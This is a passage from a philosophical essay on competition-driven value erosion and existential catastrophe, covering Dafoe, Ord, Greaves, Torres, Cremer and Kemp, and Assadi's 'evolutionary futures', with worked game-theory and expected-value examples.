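To see why, suppose that each citizen values an ordinary life at 100, a life with the shocks at 20, and being killed at 0. One citizen's payoffs then depend on what the others do:

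| | Everyone else keeps the rules | Everyone else has dropped the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen keeps taking shocks | 20 | 20 |
| The citizen stops | 0 | 100 |

Anyone who stops taking the shocks while the others keep the rules will be killed, but once the others have dropped the rules, there is no reason to continue. The society therefore has two stable states, one in which everyone takes the shocks and one in which nobody does. Everyone prefers the second, but the first can last without a dictator because nobody wants to be the only one who stops.

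If a citizen thinks there is a probability *p* that all the others will stop tomorrow, stopping has an expected value of 100*p* and continuing has an expected value of 20, so the citizen should stop if *p* is above 20 per cent. If the shocks were milder and life with them was worth 60, *p* would have to be above 60 per cent. A moderately bad society of this kind might outlast a terrible one because its members have less reason to risk stopping.

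These citizens could free themselves by agreeing to stop at noon tomorrow, since nobody would gain by breaking the agreement. Competition between rivals is usually harder to end because each rival would gain by breaking such an agreement.

### Dafoe's mechanism

The research agenda *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The first three, which Dafoe calls acute, are totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to dislodge, war between great powers, and AI systems whose goals don't match human values. The fourth, "systematic value erosion from competition", could happen even if humanity escapes the others. In this scenario, each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting to the competition to gain more power and wealth.

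An essay with the same main title, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), explains the mechanism. Groups racing to build advanced AI each have a reason to cut corners on safety, and Dafoe points out that the same pressure applies to anything else people value that gets in the way of winning. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition forces people through it.

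Suppose two rival countries can each keep strict privacy laws or drop them to grow faster. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B keeps privacy | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps privacy | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A drops it | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

A gets 2 more by dropping privacy whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and get 6 each, when they could have had 10 each. A promise to keep privacy wouldn't help, because each would do better by breaking it.

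Repeating the game can help. If each country threatens to drop privacy forever once the other does, neither gains by dropping it first, as long as both value a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as one now. But the threat fails if a country can't tell that its rival has cheated, or if falling behind once leaves it too weak to retaliate. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe accordingly expects cooperation on AI to be more likely where compliance is easy to verify and being cheated is not too dangerous.

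A reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It argues that making them 95 per cent selfish would help a good deal. Suppose this means that people give others' interests a twentieth of the weight they give their own. In the privacy example, a country that drops its laws gains 2 and its rival loses 6, so that much altruism wouldn't stop the country from dropping them. It would stop people from doing something that harmed others more than twenty times as much as it benefited them, as might be true of running a factory that poisons a river for millions of people. But the factory's owner might then lose business to a less scrupulous competitor, so the altruism would help only if competition didn't drive out the owners who had it.

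### What value erosion covers

The 2020 essay discusses value erosion alongside other dangers that are easy to miss when thinking only about a single superintelligent machine. New sensors and weapons could make nuclear war more likely. Shifts in power could upset bargains between states, inequality and surveillance could become extreme, and democracies could lose the ability to deliberate competently. Dafoe calls such dangers structural because it is hard to blame any one person or group for them. His historical example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change without anyone planning the whole result.

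He introduces the items on the list as either pathways to existential risk or "existential risk factors", Ord's term for things that raise the risk indirectly, but doesn't say which value erosion is. It could be either. If competition has destroyed nearly everything of value, the catastrophe has already happened, but if it has destroyed only privacy, the world may just be worse at preventing one.

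Dafoe uses "value erosion" for a process that can occur at any scale. His present-day examples are the loss of privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic markets. Losing all of these would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, though the process might end in one.

Like Assadi's, his account covers both decision makers who give up something they still care about and competition that spreads "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs) which lock-in bad values". In the second case, unlike in the first, there may be nobody left who regrets the loss.

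In a handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) answers an objection close to the Panglossian view that Bostrom attacked. He points out that life did not obviously improve after the Neolithic revolution, which fits the mixed evidence on the health of early farmers. Life did improve after the industrial revolution, but he suggests this may be because machines made workers more productive and powerful states came to need educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI mostly replaces workers, and governments need their citizens less, competition might stop favouring either group.

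He suggests this explanation without trying to prove it, but it gives a specific reason for Bostrom's point that past progress might not continue.

### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds based on their inhabitants' wishes.

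In an undesired dystopia, few or no people want the world they live in, but they can't coordinate to change it. Alexander's shock society is a pure case. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on dystopias. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have, although it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

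Ord names three forces that could produce an undesired dystopia. Markets can create a race to the bottom, population growth can lower the average quality of life, and evolution can favour the spread of our genes regardless of the effect on what we value. He lists these in one sentence as well-known examples and spends only a few paragraphs of the book on undesired dystopias. He says he doesn't know how likely they are. He hopes people would always see them coming and coordinate on a solution, but he isn't certain they could.

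Ord says much less about the subject than Bostrom did in 2004, and his emphasis is different. Bostrom worried mainly that the winners of the competition would not be the kind of beings we care about. The victims in Ord's undesired dystopias are much like us and know that something has gone wrong, so it is easier to agree that these dystopias are bad.

### When the inhabitants come to want it

Competition can also change what people want. Suppose that one citizen in a hundred of Alexander's society enjoys the shocks, and that children inherit their parents' attitude to them. People who hate the shocks break the rules more often and die for it. If this raises the ratio of enjoyers to everyone else by 10 per cent each generation, while the shocks stay equally strong, enjoyers become a majority after 49 generations and make up 95 per cent of the population after 80.

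In Ord's terms, the society starts as an undesired dystopia and ends as a desired one. In between, it is an enforced one, because the enjoyers gladly punish everyone who resists. A market might go through the same change without an enforced stage. If half of all workers love sixteen-hour days and take the jobs of the half who don't, some people want this world and others hate it, but nobody imposes it. The three classes combine two questions, who wants the world and what keeps it in place, whose answers can vary independently.

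Whether the final society is a dystopia depends on whose values we judge it by, as it did for Bostrom's contented workers. Anyone who calls a society a desired dystopia is judging it by some standard other than its inhabitants' own wishes.

Ord provides most of what is needed to describe the change, but he doesn't discuss a world moving from one class to another. He lists evolution among the causes of undesired dystopias, although evolution can alter what creatures want as well as how they live. His desired dystopias mostly come from ideas. People might adopt a defective ideology and make it permanent, or deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are.

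He comes closest to the missing case when he observes that truth is only one reason ideas spread. A population could come to sincerely want a bad world because the ideas in favour of it were catchy. This is a kind of selection on values, but it depends on which ideas people adopt, whereas selection in the shock society depends on which people survive and have children.

The EA Forum entry goes further and classifies Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers as a desired dystopia, with evolutionary pressure against consciousness as one possible cause. The label is an awkward fit because, if wanting something requires feeling, nobody in that world wants it or wants to leave it.

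Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment potential is lost, so a changing world is probably best classified by what its inhabitants wanted at that moment. If the shock society could still have freed itself in generation 40, but not later, when too few people wanted to stop, it would be a desired dystopia, though nobody had chosen it. If escape was already hopeless in the first generation, it would be an undesired dystopia, even if later generations were content.

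### Staying in and getting out

An undesired dystopia can be permanent only if the chance of escape becomes very small and stays that way. If each generation had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of the first 300 would succeed would be about 95 per cent. A dystopia that is merely hard to escape is therefore unlikely to last as long as humanity could.

A change in what people want is one of the more plausible reasons the chance of escape could fall towards zero. Once citizens value life with the shocks at 120 and life without them at 100, each is better off continuing whatever the others do, so the society has only one stable state. Before that point, a rumour, a respected leader or a new way to communicate in secret might have been enough to make everyone stop together.

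Distance could also make escape hopeless, if the competitors had spread too far apart to negotiate.

When each side gains by cheating, a shared wish to stop is not enough, and the parties also need a way to monitor and punish one another. Alexander, like Bostrom, concludes that a government that restrains competition only at home would probably lose to foreign rivals. He prefers a "Gardener", a power that acts on human values and that no rival can undermine. This is close to Bostrom's singleton with good values added. New technology could also end the competition without any agreement, if it made the sacrificed value useful again or made defence so easy that falling behind was harmless.

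Dafoe suggests that value erosion might be easier to manage than a sudden disaster, because it is gradual and people can watch it happen. But he adds that something so slow might not attract enough attention in time.

Ord suggests countering the spread of bad ideas by encouraging rigorous and rational debate, so that an idea's success depends more on whether it is true. This could help a society that is wrong about the facts, or one where many people still have doubts. It would probably do little for the shock society in generation 80, because its members could debate the shocks with perfect rigour and still enjoy them.

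## 2015 to 2024: Rival definitions applied to descendants with different values

All three of Ord's dystopias count as existential catastrophes because he defines one as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A permanent dystopia destroys that potential even if its inhabitants enjoy living there. Other definitions from the same years can classify the same future differently. They differ on which descendants still count as humanity, and on whether to compare a future with the best one possible or with the one people had reason to expect.

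### Definitions based on expected value

Ord had earlier co-written a different definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015). The paper starts from a simple definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like its clarity, and recommend the term "extinction risk" when people mean only extinction. But the simple definition can pick out the wrong event. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and makes escape impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. On the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had already done most of the damage.

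Bostrom's 2013 definition covers this case because the takeover destroyed humanity's potential, but it is unclear whether it covers a regime that leaves a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. Their own definition covers any event that causes the "loss of a large fraction of expected value". By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world, and they intend the probabilities used to calculate expected value to be objective.

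On this definition, humanity can suffer several existential catastrophes in a row. If people enter the regime with a slight hope of escape and later lose that hope, they have suffered two. Value erosion could also cause more than one. Suppose the expected value of the future falls from 100 to 10 when competition eliminates friendship and play, and from 10 to 1 when most of our descendants stop being conscious. Each step removes 90 per cent of the remaining value, so each counts as an existential catastrophe.

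Greaves's definition is similar but more detailed. She defines an existential catastrophe as any event that causes a "permanent loss of a large fraction" of humanity's expected value. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life, and the baseline is painless extinction, as in her formula for objective chances.

The word "permanent" excludes an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200. The sadist then dies, and life returns to normal. Without that word, the case would count, because so much suffering could lower expected value as much as extinction would. The word would also exclude a brief era of miserable uploads followed by a full recovery.

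Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities an evaluator's evidence supports. Using them makes it harder to distinguish a catastrophe from the discovery of one. Suppose historians prove that selection has irreversibly destroyed people's interest in friendship. If we judged events only by how much expected value falls when we learn they have happened, the historians' discovery would itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore asks what would follow if the event happened, holding fixed whatever came before it, an operation philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Under this test, the discovery doesn't count as a catastrophe because it didn't cause the loss of interest in friendship.

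Greaves also considers a definition that uses the value actually lost, whether or not anyone could have expected the loss. Helping a stranger across the road would then be an existential catastrophe if it affected which people were born and so led, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. She finds this only "arguably a little strange" and says it might be the right result. But this definition would make the causes of value erosion very hard to identify, since which variant spreads first can depend on tiny accidents.

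### Definitions based on potential

Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In a note that Greaves discusses, he considers defining that potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves thinks this definition would exclude many scenarios that people worry about, which are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them.

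The problem is especially serious for descendants whose values have changed. If we assume that they will act as well as possible, we assume that they will bring back everything worth having. A change in values could then never destroy humanity's potential as long as our descendants kept their intelligence and resources. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so.

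Ord is more specific about who counts as humanity. In passages quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for Convergence Analysis, he says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his definition covers them too. He also says that our potential includes what we can do for animals and other beings.

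Bostrom counts our descendants as part of humanity if they are intelligent, Greaves also requires sentience, and Ord seems to require moral agency. If our descendants were brilliant replicators that felt pleasure and pain but could not be moved by any moral argument, Bostrom and Greaves would say that humanity had survived, and the only question would be how well it had done. Ord doesn't discuss such beings, but it would be natural for him to say that humanity had ended. All three might still call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

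The post favors the wording humanity "or its descendants", which excludes any unrelated intelligent species that evolved on Earth after we had gone. It also rejects a broader definition, on which an existential catastrophe destroys the potential for value in the whole universe. Under that definition, human extinction might not qualify if aliens were likely to use our part of the universe well. The post accepts that, under its own definition tied to humanity, an existential catastrophe might turn out not to be very bad.

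### Torres's kinds of extinction

Torres approaches the same futures by dividing up extinction. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres says there are at least six types and defines three of them:

- Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction occurs if we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that we consider very important.

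Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) adds phyletic extinction, in which a species disappears by evolving into another.

These terms name outcomes and do not offer a rival definition of existential catastrophe. They are useful because two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction may want incompatible things. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future is best. Someone who hopes that posthumans will replace us opposes final extinction but may welcome terminal extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres notes that some people who regard extinction as a terrible loss should therefore count as favouring it if "humanity" means only our species.

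The same paper distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process involves suffering or early death. On further-loss views, the state can also be bad because of everything that extinction prevents. Torres holds an equivalence view.

These views differ sharply on slow value drift, because it need not kill anyone. Suppose each generation willingly raises children slightly less interested in friendship, until nobody has any interest in it. If nobody suffered or died early, an equivalence theorist would find nothing bad about the disappearance of people like us. A further-loss theorist could regard it as one of the worst things that could happen. Calling it "normative extinction" doesn't settle who is right, since the term means only that someone considers the missing attribute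 important.

### Five futures compared

The table below applies the definitions to five futures, on the assumption that each is permanent, that a much better one had been likely beforehand, and that no biological humans are left except perhaps in the minority. Greaves's definition and that of Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree on these cases, so they share the expected-value column.

| Future | 2013 definition | Loss of expected value | Destruction of potential | Kind of extinction |
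|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new species with values we endorse | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Terminal, and phyletic if it evolved from us |
| Conscious workers without valued activities | A flawed realization if those activities made up most of the achievable value | A catastrophe on a similar condition | Unclear if the workers could change their lives but never will | Terminal, and normative if they have lost an important capacity |
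| Unconscious machines | A flawed realization | A catastrophe unless the machines create beings with good lives | A catastrophe unless the machines create beings with good lives | Terminal, and either final or normative |
| A flourishing minority with a shrinking share | A flawed realization if the rest is nearly worthless | A catastrophe if the rest is nearly worthless | A catastrophe if the rest is nearly worthless and lost for good | None |
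| Colonizers who burn all resources | A flawed realization (ephemeral) | A catastrophe | A catastrophe | Final, once the last colony dies |

The new species causes the least disagreement. Only someone who values *Homo sapiens* for its own sake has lost anything, and neither Bostrom nor Greaves thinks that a species boundary matters in itself. Greaves goes further than most people probably would, writing that even if mutations in a competitor species produced our replacements, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that they were intelligent and sentient. Torres's categories still record the loss of *Homo sapiens*, which is useful even if the loss turns out to be harmless.

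How to classify the workers depends mainly on how much the missing activities were worth. Suppose people had confidently expected a world with friendship and play, and a world of nothing but work has 30 per cent of its value. The loss is 70 per cent, which passes Greaves's 50 per cent threshold but not her 90 per cent one. Whether the workers are a case of normative extinction depends instead on whether they can still enjoy things other than work. If they would still love a song but never get an evening off, it would be odd to say that people like us had died out. Workers whom competition had made unable to enjoy anything except work would be a much clearer case.

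Nearly everyone would call the future with unconscious machines an existential catastrophe, but for different reasons. On the most natural reading of Bostrom's definition, humanity survives as the machines but achieves nothing of value. For Greaves, humanity has gone extinct because the machines are not sentient. In Torres's terms, this is final extinction if we don't regard the machines as our successors and normative extinction if we do.

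Greaves credits the philosopher Adam Bales with pointing out an exception. Unconscious machines might later create enormous numbers of beings with good lives, in which case their takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity is gone. But the machines would need a reason to create such beings, and competition alone wouldn't provide one unless conscious beings were useful.

For the colonizers, the definitions disagree mostly about timing. If the colonizers spend every star's resources on expansion and leave nothing for anyone to live on, little of the future's value survives under any definition that refers to value or potential. Those definitions can place the catastrophe at the point where nobody could stop the race. Extinction happens only when the last colony runs out of fuel, perhaps billions of years later. Like the supervolcano in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example,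 it comes after most of the future's value has already been lost.

The flourishing minority is a harder case. None of Torres's types of extinction has occurred, since people with our values still exist and are doing well. But suppose they have 1 per cent of all resources and produce 1 unit of value, while the remaining resources could have produced 99 units but produce none. Then 99 per cent of the achievable value is missing. The loss of *expected* value, if any, depends on what people had reason to expect beforehand. If the evidence had suggested the minority would end up with half of all resources, its decline was a disaster, but if all the evidence had always pointed to 1 per cent, expected value never fell.

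### When drift is the default

The same difficulty affects every future in the table that people can see coming. Let a drifted future be worth 5, a good one 100, and painless extinction 0. If the chance of drift is *q*, the expected value of the future is

100 − 95*q*

When drift becomes certain, expected value falls to 5. The size of the fall depends on how likely drift already was:

| Chance of drift beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Loss when drift becomes certain |
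|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81 | 94% |
| 80% | 24 | 79% |
| 99% | 5.95 | 16% |

The drifted future and the good future that humanity missed are the same in all three rows. But if losing half of expected value is enough for an existential catastrophe, the drift qualifies in the 20 and 80 per cent rows but not in the 99 per cent row, because its prior chance must be below about 95 per cent. Greaves's stricter threshold of 90 per cent lost lowers that cut-off to about 53 per cent, so drift that was only somewhat more likely than not would fail to qualify.

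An expected-value definition may therefore exclude a terrible outcome because it was foreseen, and it can also include a much smaller loss. Suppose drift arrives as expected and leaves humanity 95 units short of what it could have achieved. The drift doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. If some later accident permanently reduces the value of the drifted future from 5 to 2, that accident does count at the lower threshold, because it removes 60 per cent of the remaining value, even though the loss is only 3 units.

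Greaves describes the general pattern using a simple model with one much better outcome and one much worse one. If the worse outcome is already nearly certain, its arrival barely changes expected value, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. The arrival of the better outcome would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises the future's expected value. In the 99 per cent row, guaranteeing the good future would multiply expected value by about 17.

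Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this description has an advantage over Bostrom's definition. His definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find this unnatural when nothing has happened. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they think it is clearer to say that the planet missed a stroke of good luck than that a catastrophe lasted billions of years.

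The comparison with a lifeless planet is only partly convincing for value drift. A drifting civilization loses the friendship and music it once had, while nobody on the lifeless planet lost anything. People who watched this happen would hardly call it a failure to get lucky, even if they had always expected it. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right that measuring against the best possible future can go too far. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance of a future a million times better than any other, almost every future, including some wonderful ones, would be a catastrophe by comparison.

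A defender of the expected-value definition might argue that the catastrophe came before the drift itself. Perhaps drift had a 20 per cent chance of happening until the first colonization probes left, and a 99 per cent chance afterwards. In that case the launch was the catastrophe, because it reduced expected value from 81 to 5.95, a loss of 93 per cent.

Greaves gives a similar answer to a puzzle about past catastrophes. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, so it can't lower expected value any further. She suggests it was still an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it began.

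This answer works if expectations used to be higher. It fails if drift has been the likely outcome for as long as groups have competed, which is close to what someone would believe if they accepted every step of Bostrom's 2004 argument and thought a singleton had always been very unlikely. In that case, the future's expected value was never high, so no single event would have destroyed most of it. Slow drift may also lack a suitable event. Greaves observes that it is natural to treat the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but not humanity's failure ever to build one. Humanity's failure ever to restrain competition looks more like the failure to build a settlement.

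Whether the onset of drift counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on which probabilities the definition uses. Suppose an optimist's evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of drift and a pessimist's supports 99 per cent, but they agree that the drifted future would be worth 5 and the good one 100. With evidential probabilities, the optimist can correctly call the onset of drift an existential catastrophe while the pessimist correctly denies it. Greaves accepts that her definition is relative to an evaluator, and suggests that one might use the evidence available to humanity as a whole. With objective probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose, they cannot both be right. But if drift was objectively almost certain, its onset would not count as an existential catastrophe even if it surprised everybody.

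None of this changes the value of preventing drift. In every row of the table, reducing the chance of drift by one percentage point adds 0.95 to expected value. Someone who maximizes expected value directly has no reason to care whether the drift qualifies as a catastrophe, but people who use the definition as a checklist may leave out the most predictable losses. For futures produced by competition, it seems better to compare the outcome with what humanity could realistically have achieved, because the verdict then doesn't depend on how pessimistic people were. This comparison would still require a definition of "realistically", which would bring probabilities back in.

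### Whose values?

The values of 5 and 100 are arbitrary, and someone has to choose such values before applying any of these definitions except simple extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, regard this as a basic fault. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the whole field to one group's values. In their account, this group combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (maximizing the sum of everyone's well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations we may be morally required to choose whatever is expected to be best for the distant future).

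They cite surveys to support the charge of unrepresentativeness. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only part of that group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. They also object that Bostrom puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same class as a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress. In a comment on the Convergence Analysis article, Torres similarly criticizes the "radical utopianism" behind the most prominent notion of existential risk.

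Cremer and Kemp propose to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of human extinction and from judgments about which forms of society are good or bad. Researchers could then estimate the chance that competition will produce a world of nothing but work without first deciding how bad such a world would be. They want a wider public to help make the moral judgments through surveys and deliberation.

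One reply is that the definitions don't name any particular values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord refer to whatever we care about, and the Convergence Analysis post interprets Ord's "potential" as the potential to bring about whatever turns out to be of value. An egalitarian could use either definition and reach egalitarian conclusions. This doesn't satisfy Cremer and Kemp, who describe the expected-value definition as a more abstract version of the same approach and argue that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions. This is a fair warning about how people use the definitions, but a weaker objection to the definitions themselves, since people could state their values openly.

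Cotton-Barratt and Ord made a milder suggestion to Greaves in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for example in some scientific settings that discourage evaluative language. Greaves responds that she would keep the concept evaluative, use it to pick out the events most worth worrying about, and then study those events in less evaluative terms. In practice this is close to the separation that Cremer and Kemp want, although researchers' values would still influence which events they study.

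She also doubts that a descriptive definition would reduce disagreement. People who use an evaluative definition agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but argue about which events qualify. Switching to a descriptive one would settle which events qualify, but people would then argue about how bad those events are. She doesn't think either argument is clearly more useful.

Value drift is another reason to keep some evaluative content in the definition. The new species with values we endorse and the workers with no valued activities are both intelligent, sentient, numerous and descended from us. A definition based only on survival, or only on the end of *Homo sapiens*, treats them alike. Someone could add a descriptive test, such as whether people still make music, but they would choose it because they thought music was valuable.

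The objection has more force for some of the five futures than for others. Probably few people of any moral outlook, not just utilitarians and transhumanists, would welcome a universe of unconscious machines. The workers are more controversial, because a hedonist, a perfectionist and a monk might value their lives very differently. The minority is more controversial still, because its shrinking share matters a great deal to someone who adds up value across the universe but may not matter at all to someone who cares mainly that good lives continue somewhere.

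Cremer and Kemp admit that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they argue that relying on one such view is risky when nobody knows which view is right. A broader range of judges would reduce that risk, but only people alive today could take part. Their descendants would have no say, even though the judges would be deciding how much those descendants' lives would be worth.

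## 2023 to 2025: Futures decided by competition rather than choice

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how societies might change before anyone judges which changes would be bad. Assadi's paper roughly follows that order. He calls a future evolutionary if competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The difference between that future and the one the dominant actors would have made, had they been able to steer the world before the competition began, must be large and lasting, but it could be for better or worse.

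Whether a future is evolutionary depends only on what people wanted beforehand, not on whether its inhabitants approve of it. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea interview about the paper, Assadi says he expects the inhabitants of almost any future to find it reasonable, since many arrangements work better when the people in them like them. A society that went from hating its situation to enjoying it would move from one of Ord's kinds of dystopia to another but remain an evolutionary future.

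Some competition falls outside the definition. A government that lets firms compete for customers has chosen that competition for a purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone a little disappointed also counts as chosen, provided the dominant actors could have reached it by bargaining. Extinction is harder to exclude, because nearly every extinction risk involves a failure to cooperate. Nuclear disarmament, for example, would be easy if every state could trust the others to disarm. Assadi therefore applies the term only to what uncontrolled competition does to humanity if it avoids near-term extinction.

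The archive hosting Assadi's paper dates it to June 2023 and lists no later version, but he qualifies several of its points in the interview.

### A lasting equilibrium, or a change in what actors value

Assadi describes two ways competition could settle the future. In the first, one set of practices wins and then keeps winning forever. So far, each technological revolution has changed which practices win. Farming societies displaced foragers, and industrial societies then displaced farming societies. If technology stopped advancing, nothing would displace the last set of winners.

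Hanson expects technological progress to slow eventually, because fixed laws of nature probably mean that most tasks have a best method. Cooling a room, for instance, takes some minimum amount of energy. Once growth in wealth slows, population growth could bring incomes back down to subsistence. Hanson calls the present a "dream time", in which people are rich enough to hold beliefs and preferences that don't help them survive. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. This increases pollution and reduces output, but these countries are rich enough to bear the losses.

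The argument is weakest on population growth. A demographic paper that Assadi recommends, listed by Hear This Idea, disputes the common claim that groups with large families must eventually make the whole population grow. Digital minds could avoid this problem because they are so easy to copy. Assadi also agrees that subsistence needn't be miserable, because it can mean the point at which a population stops growing, and people might be very happy there.

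Competition can also change what the actors themselves want. Ending the competition might end a bad equilibrium, but it wouldn't undo a change in values, which someone would have to prevent before it happened. Suppose digital minds compete from 2200 to 2500, lose all interest in music, and then form a world government that gives each of them a vote. They can now choose their future freely, but none of them will vote for music, so from the point of view of 2200, competition has still decided the outcome.

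### What could prevent it

According to Assadi, a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could each make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers the first two.

A world government could ban a practice that would otherwise spread. One might form if states gradually ceded power to it, or if one state grew much faster than the others and conquered them. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent with the industrial revolution. A comparable jump could take the United States or China from about 15 per cent today to 95 per cent. Even that might not be enough for conquest, because a poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a rich one.

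The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable. Advanced AI could help it last. People die and their successors disagree with them, but a government could copy an AI system exactly and restore an earlier version if the AI's goals drifted.

Multilateral coordination achieves the same thing without a central power. Assadi borrows an example from the economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and each moved one spot along every day. The rules were easy to enforce because anyone who fished in the wrong spot was taking fish from someone who was there to see it. Countries have similarly coordinated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

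Rivals find it harder to avoid war when they can't bind themselves to a deal. If two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the first could take 60 per cent of the disputed land without a fight. But it would then be stronger and might demand the rest. To make the deal binding, the countries could leave large sums with a neutral party as security, or jointly build machines that enforce it.

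Assadi thinks many futurists are too confident that such technology will work. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to experts reading the code but secretly cheated. The winning program could pass off objects containing very little fissile material as warheads, so a country could pretend to disarm. Advanced AI systems might be able to prove their intentions to one another, but they might also get better at faking the proof.

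A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement, because a group that can't be conquered can ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. Shulman and Christiano suggest that a group could compete as hard as anyone until it was safe and then turn to what it valued.

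But defence protects only what a group already holds. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi accepts that a race for unowned stars, like the one Hanson modelled, could favour the most obsessive colonists even without violence. None of the three conditions guarantees a chosen future. A world government might never use its power to restrain competition, or might use it badly.

### Multiplying the probabilities

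If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least the probability that they are all absent. Let G stand for a world government, C for strong multilateral coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage. Assadi's lower bound is then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone puts the chance that there will be no world government at 0.6. If there is none, they think strong coordination is as likely to fail as to succeed, and if that fails too, they give defence an even chance. The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

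These figures assume that humanity gets far enough for competition to decide its future. If there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI takes over first, the bound falls to 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. Value erosion also requires that an evolutionary future be drastically worse than what humanity could have had. If half of them are, the bound falls to 0.06. All of these inputs are invented, nobody has good evidence for any of them, and the answer changes in proportion to each.

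When the Hear This Idea interviewer asked how likely an evolutionary future was, Assadi gave a lower bound of about 10%. He called the multiplication "kind of goofy" and said that anyone who does it should stipulate that the future is irreversible.

A lower bound can be far below the real probability. In the example, the probability that at least one condition holds is 0.85. If competition still has a 40 per cent chance of deciding the future in those cases, because the world government collapses or the treaty has a loophole, the total probability is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.49. The interviewer at first mistook Assadi's figure for a full estimate and was surprised that it was so low, since competition might seem to be the default. Assadi replied that someone who sees competition as the default may expect a world government to fail to prevent it, which he found plausible.

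He mainly claims that only someone with a specific set of very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't argue for any particular number. That claim looks slightly too strong. If a person is 78 per cent confident at each step that the condition will hold, the bound is 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 1 per cent, and 78 per cent isn't extreme confidence. But the later steps are conditional on earlier failures. A world that had tried and failed to form a government would probably be bad at treaties as well, so 78 per cent would be a high estimate for the second step.

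### Is the outcome inevitable without all three?

The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. Assadi presents this assumption in the paper as a view one might take, and says in the interview that he holds it.

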